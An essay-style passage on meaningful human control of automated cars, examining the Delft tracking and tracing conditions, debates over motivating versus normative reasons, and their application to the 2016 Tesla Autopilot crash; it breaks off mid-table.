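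A person can hold a distal reason without holding any of the proximal ones. Train passengers plan to arrive at a certain time but have no intentions about when the train should brake. Someone who gets into an automated car wanting only to go home is in a similar position.

A long delay between a reason and the system's response does not change the order of reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth who wants to steer a Mars rover away from a crater, but the rover responds about 14 minutes later. The intention to steer away is still the most proximal reason, because the scale depends on how close reasons are relative to each other, and a fixed delay leaves that unchanged. The delay does affect how useful the response is, since the rover may reach the crater before the command arrives. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second of delay. Two systems could therefore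 have the same scale of reasons although one responds far too late.

### What the car did not track in 2016

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to assess the Florida crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path. If only the driver's proximal reasons counted, the car would largely satisfy tracking. It steered when he steered, slowed when he braked, and switched into and out of Autopilot as he chose. They say the car would have stopped in time if he had braked in time. This is plausible, given how long the NTSB thought he may have had to react.

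They argue that responding to these inputs would be enough for a vintage car but not for one that can drive itself some of the time. The driver intended to leave the steering and braking to Autopilot, but he also intended to arrive safely. These intentions conflicted because of Autopilot's limitations, and Tesla had not designed the car to detect this.

The car failed in two ways to respond to his intention to arrive safely. It did not detect the truck, so it could not avoid the crash by itself. It also did not detect beforehand that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not try another way of keeping him safe, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane.

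The Delft authors call this a control gap. The driver had stopped carrying out his intention to arrive safely, and the car could not always carry it out for him. A control gap can exist without an accident. Until the truck appeared, the trip was going as he intended, but only because Autopilot had encountered nothing it could not handle.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car could have stopped once the driver failed to react to its repeated requests to stay alert. This probably would not have prevented the crash, because he apparently put his hands on the wheel after each warning. The car would have needed to detect that he was not watching the road, which is closer to what the NTSB recommended.

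### How more automation can increase human control

A car that responds reliably to a plan, such as getting home safely, is much harder to build than one that responds to the brake pedal, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that it requires better automation. Better automation can therefore increase meaningful human control, provided that designers make the car more responsive to the relevant human reasons, and more human intervention does not always increase it. If the car had recognised the truck and braked, it would have carried out the driver's intentions better, even though he would have done nothing more himself.

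By the same reasoning, people who never touch the steering wheel can have control. If a car reliably follows the rules and responds to road signs, lawmakers and road designers have some control over how it drives.

This resembles the loose control that the two authors criticise in Michon's notion, since the person in the car may do nothing except choose a destination. But the car must also respond to the person's other relevant reasons and to those of other people, and somebody must satisfy the tracing condition. Without these requirements, a train passenger would count as controlling the train.

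Better automation may also make the driver less attentive, which matters because the Delft account concerns the driver and the car together. To take an invented example, if a car misses one crossing vehicle in 100 and an attentive driver notices nine out of ten of those misses, together they miss one in 1,000. If engineers improve the car so that it misses only one in 200, but the driver relaxes and notices only half of the misses, together they miss one in 400. The whole system can therefore become less responsive while its automation improves. The conclusion about automation is most secure where the car no longer relies on the driver to catch its errors.

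### From conditions to criteria

If a change to a car can give people more control over it, control must come in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had presented tracking and tracing as necessary conditions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat them as criteria, a shift they call "subtle but substantial". Designers can use criteria as goals, and to assess how far a system is under meaningful human control and how far it could be. Strict conditions would be less useful to an engineer because they would give no reason to prefer one design over another if both failed.

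Santoni de Sio and colleagues adopt this view, saying that control is "not binary" and that several people can control the same system to different extents. In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) goes further and predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control."

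Treating control as a matter of degree creates a problem for a theory meant to keep people responsible. After a fatal crash, people want to know whether the driver is to blame, and a degree of control settles that only if there is a threshold for blame. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that how much control someone needs to be morally responsible is beyond the theory's scope, because the answer depends on further philosophical, cultural and social questions. The theory can therefore show who has more control, but it cannot by itself establish that a responsibility gap has opened.

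It is also unclear how to measure the degree of tracking. The Tesla responded to almost everything its driver did during the trip. An assessor who counted the reasons it responded to would give it a high score, although it failed to respond to the driver's intention to arrive alive. The assessor would have to give some reasons more weight than others, and a reason's position on the proximity scale does not settle how much weight it should get.

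### Two rules for choosing between reasons

When reasons conflict, a car needs a way to choose between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example of an algorithm that uses only proximity:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it conflicts with no more distal reason.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

Rule 1 removes reasons, and rule 2 chooses among the rest. A driver who steers by hand along an empty road wants to keep to her own line. This doesn't conflict with any more distal reason, so the car follows the steering wheel. Without rule 2, the car could take over whenever it was able to drive itself and still carry out her plan to go home.

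The two authors offer these rules as only one possible policy for a technology that does not exist yet. They think this policy favours safety and the rules of society over individual freedom. Another policy could put some proximal reasons first and leave users with more control. The authors illustrate the algorithm with two stories.

Lucy is driving home on a winter night in dense fog. Her car has an autopilot, but she dislikes technology and steers it herself. Near a dark alley the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wrecked car that is still smoking. Lucy then pulls over safely to see what has happened. She had not seen the wreck and intended to drive straight on. That intention conflicted with her more distal plan to get home safely, so the car blocked it under rule 1. For the rest of the trip, her wish to steer did not conflict with that plan, so the car let her.

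John is going home at about the same time with the autopilot on. His car steers slowly around the wreck and then begins to pull over. John knows that he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The dashboard warns him that an emergency procedure is about to begin. The steering wheel then spins freely, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls over with its hazard lights on. It places an emergency call, and a recorded voice tells him to put on his safety vest and go and help. His use of the accelerator and his plan to go home both conflict with a legal duty to rescue. Rule 1 therefore blocks both, and the duty is the only reason left for the car to respond to.

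The paper does not necessarily recommend cars like John's. It claims more generally that a car should respond to some of its driver's distal reasons and to some of other people's, as reflected in moral and legal norms. It leaves policymakers and society to decide which ones.

In Lucy's story, they remark that it might be safer for the automation to drive in such fog, and say this matters only if someone has a more distal reason against manual driving, such as a regulation that forbids it. But Lucy's plan to get home safely is already such a reason. If the automation is safer in fog, her wish to steer conflicts with that plan from the moment she sets off, and rule 1 should block it even without a regulation. They can avoid this result by saying that a somewhat higher risk is not yet a conflict, but they would then have to say how much added risk counts as one, and they do not define "conflict".

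Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place John's duty to rescue further away in time than his plan to leave the scene. Lawmakers adopted the duty long before that night, but it requires John to act only when he reaches the wreck. The duty is therefore distal if we go by when a reason came into existence, but proximal if we go by when it calls for action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also rely on the duty's greater generality, but they give no rule for combining time with complexity when the two would order reasons differently.

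### Braking for a child

A simple case shows a more serious problem with the rules. A driver with no time to spare is on his way to an appointment when a child runs into the road, and he brakes. Three reasons are relevant, and the result depends on whether an overridden reason can still block another.

| Reason, from distal to proximal | If blocked reasons still block others | If only surviving reasons block others |
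|---|---|---|
| Injure nobody | Allowed | Allowed |
| Arrive on time | Blocked by "injure nobody" | Blocked by "injure nobody" |
| Brake for the child | Blocked by "arrive on time" | Allowed |

Rule 1 refers to any more distal reason and makes no exception for one that the rule itself has blocked, so read literally it produces the middle column. The norm against injuring people blocks the plan to arrive on time, but the plan still prevents the car from responding to the driver's foot on the brake. Only the norm is left, so under rule 2 the car must respond to it directly. If the car can detect the child, it brakes by itself and no harm is done. If it has a blind spot like Autopilot's for crossing trucks, it does not respond to the driver's braking and hits the child.

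Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not discuss such a case, and Lucy's and John's stories have the same outcome on either reading. A small change to the rules would solve the problem. The car could start with the most distal reason, work towards the most proximal, and let a reason block others only if it has not been blocked itself. It would accept "injure nobody", reject "arrive on time" and then accept "brake for the child", as in the right-hand column. Rule 2 would select braking, and the car would stop when the driver pressed the pedal.

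The corrected rules still work only if someone has included the norm against injuring people. Without it, the plan to arrive on time would be the most distal reason left, and it would block the braking on either reading. Although important, the reason to brake for a child is as proximal as a reason can be, and it prevails only because a more distal reason defeats the plan to arrive on time. A designer who uses these rules must therefore make sure that each urgent reason has a more distal one supporting it.

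People revise their plans when something urgent happens. Bratman said that plans resist reconsideration only to some extent, whereas in the two-rule algorithm a distal reason always defeats a proximal one. A driver who sees a child in the road stops trying to be on time, but the rules don't allow a proximal reason to change a distal one.

On most trips, braking for a few seconds does not really conflict with arriving on time, but this again depends on what counts as a conflict. Almost any braking delays a trip slightly, so a strict definition would rule out braking for many good reasons, while a looser one would need a threshold for how much delay a plan allows.

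Another difficulty is how to rank reasons at the same distance. Suryana reads the proximity scale as having four levels (normative, strategic, tactical and operational) and says that existing accounts do not settle which reasons take priority when several apply at once. He interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, using a car overtaking a cyclist as a case study, and derived an order of priority. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. Regulations and the safety of the traffic system matter conditionally, and other values count only when they do not compromise safety. A car may then depart from strict compliance with the law when complying would undermine something more important.

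Suppose a car can give a cyclist enough room only by crossing a solid line. Traffic law and the protection of human life are both normative reasons, so the proximity scale does not rank one above the other, whereas Suryana's order puts the cyclist's safety above the law. That order rests on the judgement of a small group of experts about one kind of manoeuvre, so it does not establish an order for driving in general. But it ranks reasons by what they protect, which the proximity scale does not.

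### Responding to reasons without understanding them

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the limits of artificial intelligence are not necessarily an obstacle to tracking, because tracking applies to the whole sociotechnical system, including its people. The system may respond to reasons because a person in it does, or because designers have built the right response into the technology. This is their reply to the objection that cars cannot recognise reasons, or conflicts between them, since that requires understanding meaning, which machines may not be able to do in the near future.

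The reply works well when designers can foresee what will matter. A speed bump outside a school slows cars for the sake of children, although neither the bump nor the car understands anything about children. The reply works less well for the two-rule algorithm, which has to detect conflicts as they arise. The car detects John's foot on the accelerator but not his reason for pressing it. He might be avoiding his duty to help or getting away from a wreck that is about to catch fire. Under the two rules these cases should probably end differently, but the pedal's movement does not distinguish them.

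People in the system could make that distinction, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also want designs that minimise the need for constant, active involvement by human controllers. Designers would then have to supply most of the understanding before the car is on the road. In the Florida crash, neither the designers nor the driver supplied it.

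## Whose reasons count, and reasons in what sense

Designers who must decide in advance what a car responds to need to know what a reason is. In the Delft account, the word covers intentions, plans, goals, norms and values. Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher also at Delft, objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that none of these is strictly a reason. He thinks the loose usage hides a choice that designers cannot avoid. People can intend things that do not serve their goals, and make plans that go against the reasons they have, so a car that follows a person's intentions or plans will sometimes act against that person's goals or reasons.

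### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On Donald Davidson's influential account, it consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy that desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting, and most philosophers take it to be a fact. When people make no mistakes, the two coincide.

Suppose a driver is about to turn left because she believes the side street is the quickest way home, but a burst pipe has flooded it. Her wish to get home and her belief about the street are her motivating reason to turn. The flood is a normative reason not to, even though she doesn't know about it. She could also be wrong about what matters. If she knows that children are leaving a school on that street but doesn't see this as a reason to slow down, she still has a normative reason to slow down. A car that tracked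 only her current motivating reasons would drive into the water, or past the school without slowing down.

This distinction differs from the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be wrong at the proximal level, about whether turning right leads off the motorway, and at the distal level, about whether getting home early will help her career.

Veluwenkamp finds "reasons" used in the motivating sense throughout the literature. In a 2018 paper about lorries that drive in automated convoys, Calvert and colleagues used the word for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour. This usage has continued since Veluwenkamp criticised it. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, counts respect for regulations among the reasons to track, but its example is a driver who wants a smooth lane change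 and should get one that she considers smooth.

### Why tracking should follow normative reasons

Veluwenkamp's argument starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which underlies the tracking condition. Fischer and Ravizza excuse people with an irresistible addiction, even though such people act on motivating reasons, since an addict wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one. But she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as the better life she would have. If control meant responding to motivating reasons, she would have it. Fischer and Ravizza must therefore mean normative reasons, and so must an account that relies on theirs for its plausibility.

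Veluwenkamp would keep the proximity scale but use it to order normative reasons. He similarly corrects Steven Umbrello's claim that a smart heating system should vary with its user's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp replies that it should vary with the user's reasons, because people can reason badly.

Reason internalists deny that normative reasons are independent of what people want. Veluwenkamp answers that many internalists tie reasons to the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so on their view a car should track those motivations rather than people's actual ones. Other internalists accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to be moral. His argument fails against them, and he says that in that case it only makes explicit an assumption of the Delft account.

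He also calls it morally problematic to design for the wrong kind of reason. In ordinary driving the harm is limited, because people's more distal intentions correct many of their mistakes. The driver at the flooded street also intends to get home safely, and a car that responded to that intention would not turn. The correction fails when nobody with influence has the right intention. In a town where drivers, engineers and councillors all think that cyclists do not belong on the road, a car that forced cyclists into the gutter would track their motivating reasons but not a normative reason that they have failed to see.

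The normative reading is less useful to the car's designers. A sensor may detect water that the driver has missed, but it cannot detect that cyclists matter, so designers can only build in what somebody believes to be a reason. Veluwenkamp provides a standard for criticising designers' choices, but designers still need a method for making those choices.

His reading is also hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on the commander's deliberate unlawful attack, since they count tracking as satisfied by reasons they call wrong. A defender of the normative reading could reply that Fischer and Ravizza require only the capacity to respond to reasons, and that murderers are responsible because they could have responded to the reasons against killing. The commander could have held the weapon back, so she and the weapon together were able to respond to those reasons, though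 the weapon alone was not. This reply preserves the verdict that she is responsible, but it makes tracking very easy to satisfy, since almost any machine would pass if a competent and informed person decides whether to switch it on.

### Reasons that everyone shares

The second half of Veluwenkamp's critique depends on a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced. A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it must refer to the person who has it. A man who drives across the country to see a woman because she is *his* mother has an agent-relative reason. If he goes because the visit will produce a certain amount of happiness, his reason is agent-neutral, and it would equally support visiting a stranger who would be just as happy to see him.

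Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because they think everyone has a reason to do whatever increases happiness. Many other consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, agree. Some of their opponents think that stealing is wrong even when one theft would prevent several others. They hold that each person has an agent-relative reason not to steal, which differs from a reason to reduce the total number of thefts.

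Veluwenkamp argues from three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

He concludes that the Delft account, as first defended, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. Anyone who accepts the account would have to reject classical utilitarianism, which is a surprising requirement for a design standard.

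He argues that the account must identify the responsible person because people have two worries about responsibility gaps. One is that nobody will be responsible for a harm, and the other is that somebody will be but no one will be able to tell who. A rule that an autonomous weapon must always minimise casualties has an admirable aim, but it does not indicate who should answer for an unjust killing.

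Veluwenkamp quotes the account's supporters to show what role tracking plays. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the people who hold the reasons shows who controls a system and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues say that drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp sees the appeal of connecting a person to a vehicle's behaviour without a direct causal link. The quotations are limited evidence, though, because only Calvert and colleagues mention responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about control, and they and their colleagues later place the question of how much control is needed for responsibility outside the theory.

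To support the third premise, he imagines a vehicle whose operator and designer both have reasons concerning what it does. To apply the tracking condition, we would find the relevant people, work out their reasons and check whether the vehicle responds to them. But if classical utilitarianism is true, the operator and the designer have the same reasons, so the vehicle's responsiveness to those reasons cannot connect it to one of them rather than the other.

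A utilitarian might object that people with the same aim may still need to do different things. A pedestrian's safety matters equally to the driver and the engineer, but only the driver can press the brake and only the engineer can repair the detector. We could then hold responsible whoever was in a position to act. This seems right, but it assigns responsibility by people's positions and not by whose reasons the car tracked, which is what Veluwenkamp's premise predicts.

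### Three ways out

Veluwenkamp suggests that supporters of the account could respond by denying that all reasons are agent-neutral, defining tracking in terms of motivating reasons, or no longer using tracking to assign responsibility.

He thinks a drawback of denying that all reasons are agent-neutral is that so many philosophers and other people accept some form of consequentialism. He adds that many writers on the subject already write as if reasons were agent-relative, so they may not mind. The drawback is probably smaller than he suggests, since the account needs only some agent-relative reasons, and most people believe that drivers and parents have special duties. But the benefit is also smaller. Suppose that everyone has an agent-relative reason not to kill. The driver, the engineer and the legislator then each have their own reason to want the car to stop for a pedestrian. A car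 that stops complies with all of these reasons, so its behaviour still does not show whose reason it tracks.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, take this approach to AI agents, which carry out long tasks for a person without asking permission at each step. Their example is a software secretary that handles a researcher's correspondence. They agree with Veluwenkamp that the software should track normative reasons, but they argue that these reasons belong to the researcher because of her roles. The grounds for keeping unpublished work confidential may hold for everyone, but the norm binds her as a member of her institution, and the software must respect it because she has delegated her correspondence to it.

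Baum and colleagues concede that their answer restricts the account to cases in which the system tracks the reasons of a person with such a role. The secretary works for one researcher, whereas a driver, a manufacturer and a regulator all have roles in how a car behaves. Those roles separate some of their reasons, since the driver has a duty to watch the road and the manufacturer has a duty to test the detector. But the pedestrian's safety falls under all three roles. In Baum and colleagues' scheme, the researcher's position also makes her answerable for harm, even if she was not at fault, because it gave her an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

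If tracking concerned motivating reasons, it would be easy under any moral theory to say whose reasons they are, because beliefs and desires belong to particular people. But the account would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory, and Veluwenkamp says its supporters would have to justify it on other grounds.

People's freedom to run their own lives might be a reason for a car not to track only normative reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a car that does. It would refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, which seems sensible. It might also refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. His decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that a car should overrule it and asks how to distinguish such cases.

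He considers a proposal by Siebert and colleagues to give cars a moral operational design domain, which would add moral limits to the technical ones. These limits could keep the car off lawns except in an emergency and stop it from evaluating the passenger's choice of destination, so it would avoid the flower bed and drive to the casino.

The gambler is not a decisive counterexample to Veluwenkamp's view. Even if the man has no good reason to go to the casino, the fact that the decision is his may be a good reason for the car to take him. A car that tracks normative reasons can therefore respect many of its passengers' wishes without treating every wish as a reason.

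Kozlovski's main objection is that normative reasons often fail to settle a choice. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A car may face a minor version of this choice between a fast motorway and a slow coast road. A moral design domain does not help, because both routes lie inside it. Kozlovski mentions Ruth Chang's view that people in this situation can commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for it, but he leaves open whether this could be combined with the tracking condition. If it can, what the passenger wants would rightly decide the matter wherever the other reasons do not settle it.

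Veluwenkamp prefers the remaining option, in which tracking requires the car to respond to the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them, and the tracing condition alone determines who is responsible for the car. This removes the clash with consequentialism. It also fits the original two conditions, which already allowed an engineer to be responsible for a car that follows legislators' reasons.

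This option has a drawback that he does not discuss. A car that reliably did what there was most reason to do would satisfy tracking even if no human had any influence over it. Tracking would then be a requirement of good driving, and only tracing would concern human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would also have to give up their claim that lawmakers gain control over a car when it responds to their rules. Some supporters may not object, since Kozlovski already describes tracking as a form of the "alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act accordingly.

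### Driver, passenger, pedestrian, manufacturer, legislator

On any of these readings, someone still has to say which reasons are relevant. At a pedestrian crossing, a car may be unable to satisfy everyone involved. The driver may want to keep up with traffic that is slightly over the speed limit, while the passenger wants to catch a train and the pedestrian wants to cross without hurrying. The manufacturer wants to avoid sudden braking because it annoys customers, and the legislator wants everyone to obey the limit.

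Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they are. The pedestrian's place is especially unclear. In the summary of their paper, the relevant reasons are those of the people "designing and deploying the system", alongside relevant facts in its surroundings. Pedestrians neither design nor deploy the system, so they would appear only among the facts. The formal definition has no such restriction, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect cars to follow some unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests. Veluwenkamp's reading makes the problem less serious, because a pedestrian's safety is a normative reason for everyone else.

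The objection is that assessors can apply the condition only after settling the hard moral questions of which reasons are "relevant" and how strongly a car ought to respond to them. Two assessors with different lists of reasons can reach opposite verdicts on the same car. Whether the car that forced John to stop at the wreck was under meaningful human control depends on whether his legal duty to rescue is on the list.

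The Delft authors largely accept this description. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the condition contains "an important normative element". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that a general theory should at least offer an objective framework for identifying and ordering reasons. They add that the choice of which reasons a particular car should track "remains a normative question" on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree. Their own framework, the proximity scale, cannot show whether a reason should be included.

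The condition still has content after this reply. A rule that bridges must carry the relevant loads is useful even though somebody else has to specify the loads, because a bridge can then fail to meet it. Some cars would fail the condition on any defensible list of relevant reasons. Every such list would include not hitting a truck crossing the road, so Autopilot failed in 2016 whatever else was relevant. The condition also requires that people can demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness, so it excludes a car whose makers cannot show what it responds to, even if it has driven well so far.

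The tracking condition cannot settle disputes about how cars ought to behave in traffic. If two people disagree about whether a car should keep to the speed limit when everyone around it is speeding, they will also disagree about whether the car is under meaningful human control.

It therefore matters who lists the relevant people and their reasons. *CARE-Drive* (2026), which proposes a way of testing AI models that make driving decisions, describes earlier systems whose designers defined both. This makes the tracking condition usable, but a manufacturer that writes its own list can choose one that its car already satisfies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want society to set the traffic rules through a public authority, which offers some protection against this.

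Whether a public authority's list can be mistaken depends on whether the tracking condition concerns motivating or normative reasons. If it concerns motivating reasons, and the legislators are the relevant people, a list that accurately records what they want cannot be mistaken. If it concerns normative reasons, a list that leaves out the safety of cyclists is mistaken even if a parliament has approved it. Critics can then say that the car fails the tracking condition, and not only that they would have preferred a different law, but they need to see the list to do so.

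## Tracing: finding a person who understands the system and answers for it

Even a complete list of the right reasons does not settle who must answer for it when a car fails to respond to one of them. If Veluwenkamp is right, tracking cannot settle that question, so we must rely on the tracing condition alone to find a responsible person. The simplest case to start with is the drunk driver.

### The drunk driver

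A man who causes a serious accident while too drunk to respond to anything on the road is still responsible for it. Earlier that evening he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive and that driving drunk might cause an accident. His responsibility traces back to that choice, which he controlled. A theory that considered only the moment of the crash would have to excuse him, because by then he lacked the capacities that responsibility requires.

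Tracing responsibility back from a crash can also clear a driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one variation in which somebody has tampered with the brakes and another in which somebody has drugged the driver's tea. The driver is just as helpless when the crash comes, but the responsibility traces to another person. They add a case in which a captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have all of them shot if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the threat to the captain, because he arranged the choice. A driver who has one second to avoid a collision that his car failed to detect is in a slightly similar position, since other people arranged his situation.

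In the usual philosophical examples, tracing connects a person's action to that same person's earlier choice. When an automated car crashes, tracing may lead back through the software that selected the manoeuvre to someone who was never in the car. Researchers at Delft therefore had to extend the idea to cover several people and machines that make decisions.

### The pilot's check and the designer's duty

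They do this with an aviation example that van den Hoven had worked on earlier. Modern airliners carry a collision avoidance system, which detects other aircraft that come dangerously close and steers the plane to safety. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system, but they may overrule it in some situations, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overruling the system on that plane.

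Suppose a pilot needs to overrule the system but it won't let him. He is "locked in", and at that moment he can do nothing to prevent a collision. According to van den Hoven, he may still be responsible for it, because pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, his responsibility traces back to that omission. Van den Hoven calls the duty to make sure that one can carry out one's other duties a "meta-task" responsibility.

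A pilot cannot check everything, so he has to assume that engineers, inspectors and mechanics did their work properly. Because he has a duty to check the system, designers and producers have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. If he checked as well as anyone in his position could and still missed a hidden fault, responsibility passes to the people who built or maintained the system.

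Drivers are much less able than pilots to make such a check. A car buyer can read the manual and try the car on familiar roads, but cannot safely test whether it would stop for a truck crossing its path. More of the burden should therefore fall on the manufacturer, but in practice it may fall on nobody. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that no one is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the assistance features in the cars they buy. The group is small and from one country, but its members' job is to judge whether drivers are competent. If they are right, drivers who misjudge these features have a better excuse than the pilot who skipped his check.

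### Why one person must meet both requirements

The same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why with a military example. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well, but do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

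With an automated car, one party may understand the system while another answers for it. For example, a manufacturer may know that its car cannot detect crossing traffic, and state in the manual that the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. The driver may accept that he will answer for any crash, but believe that the car would brake for a crossing truck.

| | Understands what the car cannot do | Accepts that they must answer for a crash |
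|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the manufacturer | Yes | No |
| Driver | No | Yes |

Between them, the engineer and the driver have everything the condition requires, but neither is likely to prevent the crash. The engineer knows that the car won't detect the truck, but thinks that watching for trucks is the driver's job. The driver thinks it is his job to prevent crashes, but sees no need to look up. Either might well have acted with both the engineer's knowledge and the driver's sense of responsibility. Tracing is meant to do more than supply someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand.

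It is unclear whether one person can understand a modern car, since separate teams write the software for detecting objects, planning a path and braking. Under the 2018 wording, however, it is enough for somebody to be "in the position to" understand the system's capabilities and effects. A safety manager who can read every team's test reports could qualify without having written any of the code.

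Users face a harder version of the problem. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, has listed what a general must consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that battlespace, whether the situation calls for closer supervision, and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn against assuming that commanders will do all this just because official procedures require it. A driver has to answer similar questions about each new road, without staff and usually without training.

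### Tracing the Florida crash

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, apply the two conditions to the 2016 Florida crash and to two crashes from 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California. They judge that all three cars failed the tracking condition because none took suitable action to avoid the collision.

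Their discussion of tracing starts with the drivers. They divide understanding into "know-that", conceptual knowledge of the system, and "know-how", the ability to use it correctly. They infer that the drivers trusted the automation enough to watch it as little as they did. None of the drivers reacted adequately, and research suggests that people in general cannot supervise automation well for long. They therefore find it "highly doubtful" that the drivers could properly appreciate what the system would do or how well they themselves would react. They think the drivers could more easily have understood that others would hold them responsible.

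For the Florida driver, this is an inference from his behaviour, because he died before anyone could ask him what he believed. He had used Autopilot before and posted videos of it online, including one in which he credited it with avoiding a collision. That experience could have taught him much about what the car did well without teaching him how it handled crossing trucks.

If the driver lacked the necessary understanding, the next candidates are the people who designed the system. Calvert and colleagues list both the driver and the designer as people who might have meaningful human control at SAE levels 1 to 3, and only the designer at levels 4 and 5. They call the list illustrative because it leaves out regulators and road builders. Somebody at Tesla was in a position to know about the blind spot, which the NTSB attributed to the car's design. Calvert and colleagues also write in their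 summary of the crash that the system was working as designed, but elsewhere in the same paper they blame an impaired sensor. The difference matters for tracing because designers can know the limits of their design in advance, whereas a damaged sensor could have surprised everyone.

Whether anyone at Tesla met the other requirement depends on which of the 2018 paper's two wordings we use. Tesla's engineers were surely in a position to understand that others might blame them, so under the weaker wording the tracing condition was satisfied and there was no responsibility gap. But almost any car whose maker employs competent engineers would pass by that standard.

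If the condition requires that somebody actually felt responsible, the available evidence suggests that nobody did. The manual made paying attention the driver's job, while the software let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods on a type of road that the manual excluded. This doesn't prove what any engineer thought, but it suggests that people at Tesla regarded a driver's misplaced trust as the driver's problem. If so, the Florida crash closely matches the case of the engineer and driver in the table above. Only this stricter wording distinguishes a car whose makers accept misplaced trust as their problem from one whose makers do not.

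### The evaluation cascade

Verdicts like these depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. To make that judgement more systematic, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, broke automated driving into components of the vehicle and the driver, so that an assessor could follow the chain of control through them. Their evaluation cascade is a table for rating how far a system meets the tracing condition. The assessor scores each person involved, such as the driver or a designer, on each of four aspects. The scale has six points and presumably runs from 0 to 5, since the published scores are out of 5.

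| Row | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|
| A | How far operational control is being exerted over the vehicle |
| B | How far a human is involved |
| C | How well that person can understand and use the system |
| D | How well that person can understand their moral responsibility for the system |

Rows C and D are the two requirements of the tracing condition. Rows A and B are preliminary, since human control requires that something operates the vehicle and that a human is involved.

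Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain how to turn these ratings into one result:

1. In each row, take the highest score that any person received. Their reason is that if one person performs perfectly on an aspect, other people's scores matter less.
2. Work down the table. The "critical score" for row A is simply its highest score. For each later row, it is either that row's highest score or the critical score of the row above, whichever is lower.
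3. The critical score for row D is the final score.

The final score is therefore the lowest of the four row maxima, min(max A, max B, max C, max D), so one weak row limits the result however strong the others are.

The group's published example is a dual-mode vehicle. According to Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, the scenario has an inattentive driver who struggles to retake control. The critical scores were:

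| Row | Critical score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| A: Operational control | 5 |
| B: Human involvement | 4 |
| C: Understanding of the system | 2 |
| D: Understanding of responsibility | 2 |
| **Final score** | **2** |

Santoni de Sio and colleagues take this to show that it is fairly easy to establish who or what is operating the car, but much harder to find someone who fully understands its effects and their own responsibility for them. They present this as a challenge for designers.

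The 2 in row D is ambiguous. Because a critical score can never exceed the one above it, row D would show 2 even if somebody had scored 5 for understanding their responsibility. The difference matters to a designer because better training might help people who misunderstand the car, whereas a clearer division of roles would help people who don't realise that they are answerable for it.

Row A has a different problem, because the paper attributes its 5 to the automated control system, although the scoring rule refers to human agents. If steering by software counts, every working automated car will score well in row A, so the row adds little information. If only human steering counts, a driverless car scores close to zero and the cascade limits its final score accordingly, even though, on the Delft account, people can control a car without operating it.

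The most serious problem is in the first step, which compares people separately in each row. The highest score in row C can come from one person and the highest in row D from another. To see what follows, suppose an assessor gives these invented scores to the engineer and driver who each had half the picture:

| | Engineer | Driver | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: Understanding of the system | 5 | 1 | 5 |
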